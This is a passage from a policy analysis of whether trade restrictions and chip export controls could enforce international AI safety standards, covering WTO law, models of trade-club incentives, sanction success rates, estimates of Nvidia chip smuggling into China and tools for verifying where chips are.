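None of these situations covers restrictions that enforce a safety standard any country can meet. A government without an AI regulator may be careless, but that isn't a breakdown in relations. The military clause fits even worse, because the scheme that Trager and colleagues propose deliberately excludes military AI. A member could hardly claim that it was refusing chips to keep them from an army if it would supply them once that army's government passed a law on civilian AI.

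The treaty's drafters gave nuclear materials their own clause in 1947, which makes it easier for nuclear exporters to defend their controls. AI chips have no such clause. The danger from AI therefore has to fall within one of the other situations the treaty lists, even if an exporting country argues, perhaps rightly, that a model able to help design a pandemic threatens its essential security as much as a foreign army does. *The national security exception at the WTO* argues that a government can't define essential security to suit its own politics, because the treaty uses the word "essential" rather than "national".

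The two kinds of exception therefore suit different policies. Keeping a policy open to every country makes it easier to defend under the general exceptions but weakens a claim of emergency. Aiming a control at a hostile army strengthens a claim of emergency but makes the control harder to defend under the general exceptions. A government that presents one chip rule as both a safety standard and a way to hold back China makes each defence less convincing.

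### The complaint over American chip controls

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022 (DS615). It alleges that they breach the most-favoured-nation rule, Article XI, and the treaties on services, investment and patents. It also argues that the United States stretches the idea of security to preserve its technological lead. The United States agreed to talks but replied that security issues are "political matters not susceptible to review" at the WTO.

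The case has hardly moved since. China expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, but Jaffe reported in April 2026 that it had not gone to a panel. The US Trade Representative's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists it as pending. When the US government moved in June 2026 to close what it called loopholes in the controls, China's commerce ministry demanded an end to "discriminatory measures", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

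China could have asked for a panel as early as February 2023. It probably delayed partly because it uses export controls too, and a ruling that narrowed the security exception would make its own controls harder to defend. In December 2024, for example, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to new chip controls, though it later suspended some of these restrictions. China may also see little point in winning a case that the United States can block.

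### What a ruling is worth

The United States can block a ruling by appealing it. WTO members can't adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has no judges to hear one. The loser then has no final ruling to obey, and the winner can't get permission to retaliate. Lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". At the end of 2022, appeals in 25 disputes were waiting, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023*. In February 2026, the United States appealed another ruling, in China's challenge to American tax credits for clean energy, according to LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal*.

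The Appellate Body is empty because the United States has refused to let members appoint new judges. The United States objects, among other things, that the judges missed deadlines and treated their own past decisions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, to begin filling the vacancies. The United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

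Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead. China and the EU belong to this arrangement, but the United States doesn't. China could therefore obtain a final ruling against an EU ban on Chinese AI, but probably not against an American one. The legal risk falls mainly on the governments most willing to follow WTO rulings, and a certification scheme would need many of them to join.

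A final ruling would still be a slow remedy. The shrimp dispute lasted five years, long enough for most AI chips to go out of date. The winner doesn't receive compensation for past losses. If the loser won't comply, the winner may restrict an equivalent value of the loser's trade, which does little for a small country. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by up to $21 million a year over American gambling laws, and Antigua was still complaining of non-compliance more than a decade later.

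Trade law still matters to a government that can escape a ruling. If its ban is unlawful, a country that loses trade can restrict trade in return without waiting for permission, and other governments are more likely to sympathise with that country. A scheme that claims to enforce international rules also loses credibility if its members must ignore other international rules to run it.

### The safest designs

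For imports, the safest design would be a set of product tests open to companies from every country. Developers licensed by a certified country's regulator could skip most of the tests, while those from uncertified countries could still enter by passing them at their own expense. Governments would apply the same safety rules at home, publish their criteria, explain refusals and allow appeals. The services treaty's recognition provision supports this approach. So does a newer agreement among some WTO members, which favours objective criteria and open standard-setting, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation*. The delay and expense of testing would still put some pressure on the governments of uncertified countries, though much less than a ban would.

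A ban on whole countries would be legally riskier. Members could make it easier to defend by limiting it to models that are dangerous in themselves, offering every country membership on equal terms, and exempting developers that prove their models safe. The widest version, which covers any product whose supply chain includes uncertified AI, would be the hardest to defend because it would keep out harmless goods.

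Export restrictions on chips are easiest to defend when the exporting country refuses a particular buyer on evidence that the buyer supplies an army. The next easiest to defend are published safety conditions on sales that also apply to the exporting country's own data centres. Refusing to supply an entire country because it has no AI law is the hardest to defend. The exporting country would have to rely on the health exception and show that no milder measure would work.

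Governments that wanted a stronger scheme could ask the WTO for a waiver. Members granted one in 2003, and have renewed it several times, for the Kimberley Process, under which participating countries trade rough diamonds only with each other and certify that the diamonds haven't financed rebel groups. An AI waiver would formally need the support of three quarters of the members, but they usually decide by consensus, so an uncertified country could try to block it. A binding UN Security Council resolution would also bring the restrictions within the security exception, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto one.

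## When the threat of lost trade changes a government's policy

Even a lawful restriction achieves little if the target government would rather lose the trade than change its AI laws. That government will compare the economic losses from the restriction with the drawbacks of adopting the standard. It will also consider whether the countries making the threat will carry it out, because they would lose trade too.

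### A worked example

Suppose a country earns 10 units a year from selling AI abroad, after expenses, and meeting the standard would cost it 3 a year. Members of a *trade club*, a group of countries that share the standard and restrict trade with outsiders, buy a share *s* of its AI exports. If they ban its products, it loses 10*s*, so it does better by complying if

10*s* > 3

The club therefore needs more than 30 percent of the country's market. If members also refuse to sell it chips, which costs it another *k* a year, it does better by complying if

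*s* > (3 − *k*) / 10

If *k* is 2, the club needs only a little over 10 percent of the market. If *k* is more than 3, withholding chips is enough on its own, even against a country that sells no AI abroad.

The value of *k* starts small because the country still has the chips it bought earlier, and it grows as those chips become outdated. It shrinks again as the country finds substitutes, such as a rival supplier's chips, rented computing power or more efficient algorithms. If *k* falls from 2 to 0.5, the share the club needs rises from 10 to 25 percent. A government that expects good substitutes within a few years may decide to hold out until then.

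The country can also look for other customers. If it could replace 40 percent of the lost sales at the same profit, an import ban would cost it only 6*s*, and a club relying on that ban alone would need to make up half of the country's market.

Doubts about enforcement weaken the threat in the same way. If the government puts the chance of enforcement at *q*, it complies only if *q* × (10*s* + *k*) > 3. A club with half of the market and a *k* of 1 threatens a loss of 6, so the government complies only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 50%.

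### Threats that cost the enforcers

Suppose enforcing a ban would cost the club's members 2 units a year. The threat costs them nothing if the country gives in. If it refuses, carrying out the threat would cost them 2 units a year, even though the threat has already failed to persuade the country. They might still impose the ban, in the hope that the country changes its mind or to impress other countries, but the country has good reason to doubt that they will.

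Harsher penalties tend to be less credible, as Barrett warns, so they can also be less effective. If the club doubled the threatened loss from 6 to 12, and the target's estimate of the chance of enforcement fell from 60 to 20 percent, the expected loss would drop from 3.6 to 2.4 and the target would stop complying.

Threats are more believable when the enforcer loses little by carrying them out. Barrett gives the example of American steel tariffs, which the World Trade Organization ruled illegal in 2003. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, the state that had decided the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start, so the EU never imposed them.

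Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade threat was credible for a related reason: members had their own interest in keeping production of the banned chemicals from moving abroad. A government's own interest in enforcing AI restrictions varies from case to case. It has reason to keep out a dangerous chatbot, but much less reason to ban a harmless medical scanner or refuse to sell chips to a friendly country.

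### How membership can tip

The share *s* grows as countries join. A club that starts with 35 percent of the market can attract a country that needs 30 percent. If that country is a large buyer, the club may then have enough of the market to attract one that needs 40 percent.

But a country can also lose trade by joining. Countries outside the club may retaliate against its members, and members may have to stop supplying AI to outsiders. If the country in the example would lose all its sales outside the club by joining, it gains only if 10*s* is greater than 3 + 10(1 − *s*). With an import ban alone, the share the club needs then rises from 30 to 65 percent.

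*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds the same pattern in a model of identical countries. When countries outside the agreement can retaliate, a country gains by joining only if more than half of the others have already joined. If the others are evenly split, it loses the same amount of trade either way, but joining also means paying for the standard. There are then two stable outcomes: everyone joins or nobody does. If the standard costs more than trading freely with everyone is worth, the only stable outcome is that nobody joins.

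A treaty can overcome this obstacle with a *minimum participation clause*, which delays the obligations until enough countries have signed, so signing is safe even if too few others follow. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) showed that a credible threat of trade sanctions combined with such a clause can bring about full cooperation without any country restricting trade.

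Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on students at two German universities, who played for small sums in groups of five. Each player chose whether to contribute to a common good, and the groups voted on whether to tie trade to contributing. In one version, a single vote could impose the link. In the other, the link needed enough votes to pass the tipping point, and everyone who voted for it had to contribute.

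| Version | Groups that tried the link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One vote, large gains from trade | 19 of 20 | 15 coordinated well, 4 failed |
| One vote, small gains from trade | 20 of 20 | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Binding majority, large gains from trade | 19 of 20 | Almost all coordinated well |
| Binding majority, small gains from trade | 15 of 20 | All 15 succeeded |

Three quarters of the groups adopted the binding version even when trade was worth little. This result is more informative than the groups' later success, which the binding version almost guaranteed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022), in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements*, conclude that a majority has to agree and be committed to contributing. Five equal players are a poor model of world politics, though, because none had the outsized power of the United States or China.

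An AI treaty could do the same by delaying its trade bans until members accounted for a set share of the world's AI market. But the country in the example would need members to buy 65 percent of its AI exports, which is impossible if one large holdout buys more than 35 percent.

### Simulated climate clubs

The best-known model of such a club is in *Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus. Members set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, tried 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, and assumed that each region would do whatever maximised its national income.

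No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3 percent brought in all or nearly all regions. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved more than 90 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff left some regions outside. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target, because so many regions chose to pay the tariff instead of joining.

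A demanding AI standard could fail in the same way. If stricter rules doubled the cost of complying from 3 to 6, a club relying on an import ban would need 60 percent of the country's market instead of 30. A less strict standard might reduce danger more because the country would be more likely to comply with it.

Nordhaus's figures for the United States show why his tariffs are so effective. The figures assume a $25 carbon price, a 4 percent tariff, and a club that already includes the other rich countries.

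| Billions of dollars a year | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Effect of the tariffs | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | +35.5 | −8.6 |

Joining leaves the United States $44.1 billion better off than staying out. Most of this comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by taxing imports from countries that still stay out. A large importer can profit from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business.

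A ban on AI products brings in no such revenue, and refusing to sell chips loses revenue. If the United States gained nothing from enforcement in Nordhaus's example, its advantage from joining would fall to $7.4 billion. If enforcement cost it more than that, it would be better off not joining.

Nordhaus also assumes that governments will amend trade law to forbid retaliation against the club. Barrett and Dannenberg reply that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because fear of retaliation is what keeps countries from raising tariffs.

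Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, find that a climate club that taxes trade with outsiders can work even if the outsiders retaliate with trade taxes of their own. The strictest standard the club could sustain, meaning the highest carbon price at which every country would join, depended heavily on who founded it. That price was $53 a ton if the EU and the United States were the founders, and $89 if China was also one. The club with all three founders achieved 68 percent of the emissions cuts that an ideal worldwide carbon tax would bring, compared with 33 percent for a club founded by the EU alone.

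These results also rely on tariffs designed to benefit members at outsiders' expense. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled a threatened embargo, which is closer than a tariff to an AI trade ban. In their model, the threat could stabilise an agreement in some cases but was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive in others, depending partly on how much the countries differed.

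### From carbon to AI

Nordhaus's tariff covers all of an outsider's exports to the club, while a ban on AI products covers only those products. He rejected a narrower tariff based on the carbon in each product because it would put too little pressure on governments. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, for example, so such a tariff would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. A ban on AI products would have little effect on a developer that sells mainly at home. Export controls on chips could still affect that developer, which is a strong argument for using both restrictions.

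Partial membership also works better for a climate club than for an AI club, because climate harm depends on total emissions. If countries responsible for 90 percent of emissions join a climate club, it gets most of the benefit. An AI club that covers 90 percent of the industry could still be exposed to one outside developer that publishes a dangerous model. But few countries can train frontier models, so an AI club needs to persuade far fewer governments.

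Governments may have less incentive to leave the work to others on AI than on climate change. Nordhaus estimates that countries on average suffer less than 10 percent of the climate damage their own emissions cause. A badly tested AI model could do much of its harm in the country that built it, and a government that recognises this would have more reason to comply.

Nordhaus's assumption that governments maximise national income is the one least likely to carry over to AI. He deliberately leaves out ideology, party politics and short-sightedness. In a dispute over AI, the exporters who would lose from a ban may have less influence than the officials who think the standard would weaken the country.

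### How often sanctions succeed

Historical data on sanctions include these political motives. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's 1985 study, the usual starting point, counted 36 percent of sanctions as successes, and later editions put the figure at 34 percent, according to the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness (Week 3)*. In the Global Sanctions Data Base, which is newer and larger, sanctions completely achieved their goals in 35 percent of cases, as The New York Times (2022) reported.

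CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the academic consensus on the success rate of conventional trade and financial sanctions at about 40 percent. It gives a rate of about 20 percent for most targeted sanctions, such as those on a single sector. AI restrictions would be sectoral, so the lower figure may be the better guide.

All these rates depend on what researchers count as a success. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes in the second edition of Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's work and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the others to the use or threat of military force.

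The figures also leave out threats that worked before anyone imposed a sanction. *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a dataset that includes them. Governments never imposed sanctions in almost half of the cases in which they threatened to, according to Game Theory 101's *The TIES Database*. Some targets had given in, and some of the threats were bluffs. The New York Times reported that the overall success rate is higher when researchers also count threats.

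Studying only the sanctions that were imposed can understate how often threats work. Suppose governments make 100 threats. In 30 cases the target gives in at once, in 20 the enforcer backs down, and in the other 50 the enforcer imposes sanctions, which succeed 17 times. Someone who studied only the imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 34 percent, even though 47 of the 100 threats worked.

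Threats have an advantage over imposed sanctions because the targets most willing to give in do so early. By the time an enforcer imposes sanctions, it usually faces a government that has already decided to accept the loss. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites research by Bapat and colleagues that found threats of severe costs far more effective than other threats. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* also finds that threats work better as the target's expected loss grows. Compared with imposed sanctions, threats do especially well when there is less uncertainty between the two sides and when backing down would hurt the enforcing government politically at home.

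These findings support publishing an AI standard with a fixed deadline and an automatic penalty, so that the target government has less to guess about. They are consistent with the EU's fishing cards, under which most warnings ended without any loss of trade.

But governments choose whom to threaten, and they tend to avoid hopeless cases. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a club applied one rule to every country, including those nobody would normally try to coerce. About a quarter of the episodes in Morgan and colleagues' dataset concern security, and most are ordinary economic disputes. A small country's reluctance to pay for an AI regulator might resemble one of those disputes, but a great power's refusal to slow its leading developers probably wouldn't.

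### When a government sees AI as vital to its security

Some governments may believe that falling behind in AI would leave them open to attack or domination. Suppose the country in the example values its freedom to develop AI without foreign limits at 20 units a year. Adding this to the ordinary cost of complying brings the total to 23. Refusing would cost it only 12, including 2 from the loss of chips, even if every other country banned its AI.

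Governments have accepted enormous losses over matters they considered vital. The embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq roughly half of its pre-war national product, but it withdrew only when a military coalition drove it out.

Economic pressure has sometimes changed a government's security policy when the demand was limited or the government depended on the country applying the pressure for protection. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, after the United States threatened its nuclear financing and their alliance. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after years of financial sanctions, but the agreement let it keep enriching uranium to a low level. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which gave other governments reason to doubt that concessions would bring lasting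 relief.

A club can try to reduce the security loss from complying instead of increasing the penalty. A country gives up much less by accepting limits if its main rival accepts them too. In the example, a credible promise from the rival might cut the security loss from 20 to 4. The total loss from complying would then be 7, so the threatened trade loss of 12 would be enough to make the country comply. Each side would need to trust that the other was complying, and trade restrictions can't create that trust.

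Excluding military AI, as Trager and colleagues propose, also lowers the security cost of complying, though it leaves military projects uncovered.

### Rewards

A club can also reward a country for complying. If an import ban would cost the country 2 and complying would cost it 3, a reward worth slightly more than 1 makes complying the better choice.

A threatened penalty costs the club money only if the threat fails, but the club has to pay a reward when a country complies, usually every year. It may also have to reward countries that would have complied anyway, because other members would resent seeing only the reluctant ones paid. Governments then have a reason to exaggerate the cost of complying or to delay joining until the offer improves.

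Nordhaus leaves payments between members out of his model because bargaining over them can break up a coalition. Suppose three countries gain 300 units by cooperating, share them equally and make decisions by majority. Two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and a new majority can overturn any division in the same way. He would, however, excuse very poor countries from the obligations until their incomes rose.

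In practice, countries have managed such payments in treaties by agreeing on a formula. Rich countries contributed to the ozone fund, for example, according to their usual shares of United Nations costs.

A continuing reward, such as the subsidised access O'Keefe proposes, can also become a threat, because the giver can withdraw it. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* argues similarly that foreign aid gives the donor leverage over the recipient.

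The Emirati technology company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei technology before it could receive equipment for its partnership with Microsoft, according to the Carnegie Endowment. These concessions concerned security and rivalry with China, not AI safety, but they show that the offer of American chips can influence a willing buyer.

The Carnegie Endowment also lists other concessions that Washington could demand for chips, including votes at the United Nations, military bases and smaller trade surpluses with the United States. Each extra demand makes it harder for the buyer to comply. If American officials use their leverage for these aims, they will have less left for AI safety, and the buyer may conclude that safety was never the main purpose. They could also overestimate how much buyers need American chips, and get neither the concession nor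 the sale because the buyer turns to China.

### When domestic producers write the rules

A ban on foreign AI helps domestic AI companies, so they will lobby for it even when it hurts their customers. This makes enforcement more likely. But they will also lobby to keep the ban after the foreign country has complied, which weakens that country's reason to comply.

Nordhaus's club has the same problem, because the $36.7 billion that the United States gains from the tariffs depends on some countries staying outside. A member could therefore lose money when the last of them joins. Nordhaus warns that such a club endangers the open trading system and is worth having only if its benefits clearly justify the risk.

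Producers can also shape the standard. Trager and colleagues observe that a few private companies have most of the expertise needed to write AI standards, and they call industry capture of standards bodies "an ever-present concern". A leading developer could sincerely recommend the tests it already runs. If those tests cost $20 million per model, they would be a minor expense for that developer and could keep a smaller foreign competitor out of the market.

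American rules on catfish show that a foreign government can meet a safety standard even when the standard has a protectionist origin. In 2008, American catfish farmers persuaded Congress to move inspections to the Department of Agriculture, which requires exporting countries to prove that their inspection systems are equivalent to its own. Congress's auditors later concluded that the change wouldn't make catfish safer. Vietnam, a major exporter, passed the assessment in 2019 and kept its access to the American market.

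Penalties can also lead governments to make a standard less strict. Barrett warns that when a treaty gains an enforcement mechanism, its members may weaken their obligations to avoid punishment. An AI club could therefore end up with rules that are stricter for foreign competitors than for its own developers.

Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing the voting system of the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood. Its members vote in environmental, social and economic groups of equal weight, so companies can't outvote everyone else. A club could also make its restrictions expire unless an independent assessor finds that the target still falls short. Domestic producers would then need a new decision to keep a competitor out, instead of only having to stop the club from lifting the restriction.

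## How much controlled compute escapes and how it can be detected

A country that can't buy AI chips legally may still get them from smugglers or rent them in another country's data centre. Either route reduces the loss that a trade club can threaten to impose. China has the most reason to use both, so almost all the estimates concern China. These are rough because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies rarely name their customers.

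### Estimates of smuggled chips

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. In late 2023, the think tank CNAS judged that smuggling to China was still fairly small but would probably grow. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares the main estimates for the following two years. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

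| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

To estimate smuggling, CNAS multiplied the likely number of Chinese sellers by a guess at how many chips each one sold. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* projected that estimate into 2025. It allowed for faster chips and for the temporary American ban on the H20, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to smuggle.

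Epoch AI combined two estimates of how much computing power had been smuggled into China. The first started with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second counted sellers and sales inside China, much as CNAS had, and came to about 700,000. The combined estimate would be roughly a third of China's computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

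The result depends heavily on what share of smuggling investigators detect. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If known cases brought 200,000 H100-equivalents to China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

The estimates agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers. ChinaTalk also raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single American indictment. Two cases, neither of them proved in court, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions. One involves servers made by Super Micro, and the other involves a Singaporean company called Megaspeed.

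Estimates based on trade records alone are far smaller. The research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, and calls this an undercount. American officials agree that smuggling happens but have disagreed about its scale. In 2025 The Decoder reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, considered smuggling an established fact. That year, according to Tom's Hardware, people familiar with government investigations doubted that any organised network could supply more than 100,000 chips.

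### The 1.5-gigawatt figure

The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published a much larger figure on 12 November 2026. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for that market. They took the figure from a model of chip production and shipments that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The public article gives no time period, breakdown by chip or margin of error.

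The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts could run depends on how much power each one uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure to as many as 1.5 million chips, which works out to one kilowatt each. A recent Nvidia chip draws about that much by itself, but a data centre also has to power its other processors, network and cooling. At two kilowatts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would run 750,000 chips. If they were all B200s, they would have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, slightly above the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, however, so both figures could be right if smuggling grew quickly in 2026.

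SemiAnalysis published some of its evidence on 4 December. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of that gap could be innocent. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so a Taiwanese server resold to China by a Malaysian company counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

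Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. SemiAnalysis puts this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the prices in the Super Micro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, that would buy roughly 350,000 chips in a year. But the customs category also covers ordinary servers, and nobody can tell from an average price which chips were inside.

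### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The main cases vary greatly in size and in how far they have progressed. The table draws on Epoch AI, Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), and Morales's *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China* (2026).

| Case | Allegation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s went to China | Guilty plea |
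| Super Micro servers, United States | $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, and many then went to China | Charges against individuals; Super Micro itself not charged |
| Aperia, Singapore | Its chief executive ran a smuggling operation, involving about 10,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count | He has pleaded not guilty |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | Some of its chips went to China | Criminal investigation; Megaspeed denies smuggling |
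| Taiwanese indictments | 74 servers reached China, and officials intercepted 56 | Charges filed |

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which included the Hao Global case, in December 2025, on the same day that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China (The Wire China, 2026). The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global plea are less than 0.3 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

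In March 2026, prosecutors charged Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others. According to Epoch AI, the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages imply that most of the $2.5 billion worth did. A new indictment on 8 December added Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao. Prosecutors allege that he used his companies to hide orders for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with military ties, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They also allege that the scheme deceived American inspectors about servers that had already left for China. Liaw is awaiting trial. Epoch AI had treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, so any overlap between them would lower its total of allegedly smuggled chips.

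Megaspeed rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia checked at the US government's request in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it hasn't published a count. The number missing could therefore be from almost none to about 50,000.

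The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that, according to American authorities, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

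Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he didn't believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. These statements cover only what he and Nvidia believed, so they leave open whether Megaspeed's chips reached China.

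Senators also questioned Jensen Huang about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He testified that he had never given her confidential information. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

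### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally until November 2026, because the chips never entered China. ChinaTalk estimates that they rented the equivalent of about 1.03 million H100s, more than twice its median estimate for smuggled chips. The range is 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up the clusters identified by journalists and public documents, the largest of which serves TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in Johor, Malaysia. It then applied a multiplier for clusters nobody had found, which is largely guesswork. None of the four major American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power Chinese firms used. By these estimates, rented and smuggled chips together supply about half of the computing power available to China.

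ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are useful for large training runs, because of the delay in sending signals between China and the data centre. That delay shouldn't matter much, since the chips mainly exchange data with one another within the data centre. Chinese restrictions on sending data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

The November rule, which requires licences for chips going to large data centres that serve Chinese companies, has already disrupted supply. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), the journalist Jing Yang says the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot now have money for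 more computing power than they can get. Nobody has yet measured a fall in rented compute, and existing services are still in their grace period.

Patel and colleagues would rather have Chinese developers rent chips abroad than own them in China, because the United States can monitor a rented chip and cut off access almost immediately. Their argument also applies, to some extent, to a certification scheme. Members could let companies from an uncertified country rent chips in a certified one, where the local regulator would license their training runs. If members banned renting as well, some customers would probably turn to smugglers, and no regulator would see what they trained.

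### Tools for finding chips

Some ways to track chips need only records and inspectors, while others depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet. The ratings below come mainly from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

| Tool | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registry with inspections | Whether chips are where their owner says | Usable now, with access to the buildings |
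| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used and for how long | Usable now, within one company |
| Power monitoring | That a large data centre is running | Usable now, but can't identify AI training by itself |
| Customer identity checks | Who is renting the chips | Near-term |
| Signal delay | That a chip is within a certain distance | Secure versions need better-protected chips |
| Metering on the chip | How much computation the chip has done | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |

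With a chip registry like the one Belfield proposes, inspectors can ask to see a random sample. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and they ask for *n* chips, the chance of discovering at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips (about 37 percent) had been missing, ten random requests would have had a 99 percent chance of revealing that chips were missing. If only 1 percent were missing, inspectors would need about 300 requests for a 95 percent chance. Inspectors have to check the serial numbers on the chips, because a count of servers is easier to fake.

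The main shortage is staff. In the mid-2020s BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, and they had to check every kind of controlled good, not just chips. However, officials can do some checks from a desk. Grunewald notes that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the Super Micro servers would have needed over 100 megawatts to run them, when Thailand's data centres had only a few hundred megawatts in total.

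A chip can show roughly where it is by replying quickly to a message. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies in *t* milliseconds is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip that is meant to be in Johor, just across the border, and gets a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and about 17 even if the signal travelled through the air at the full speed of light.

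A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because network congestion can also delay replies from nearby chips. The test also works only if the right chip is replying. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart identify theft of that key as the main weakness, since another device could then answer in the chip's place.

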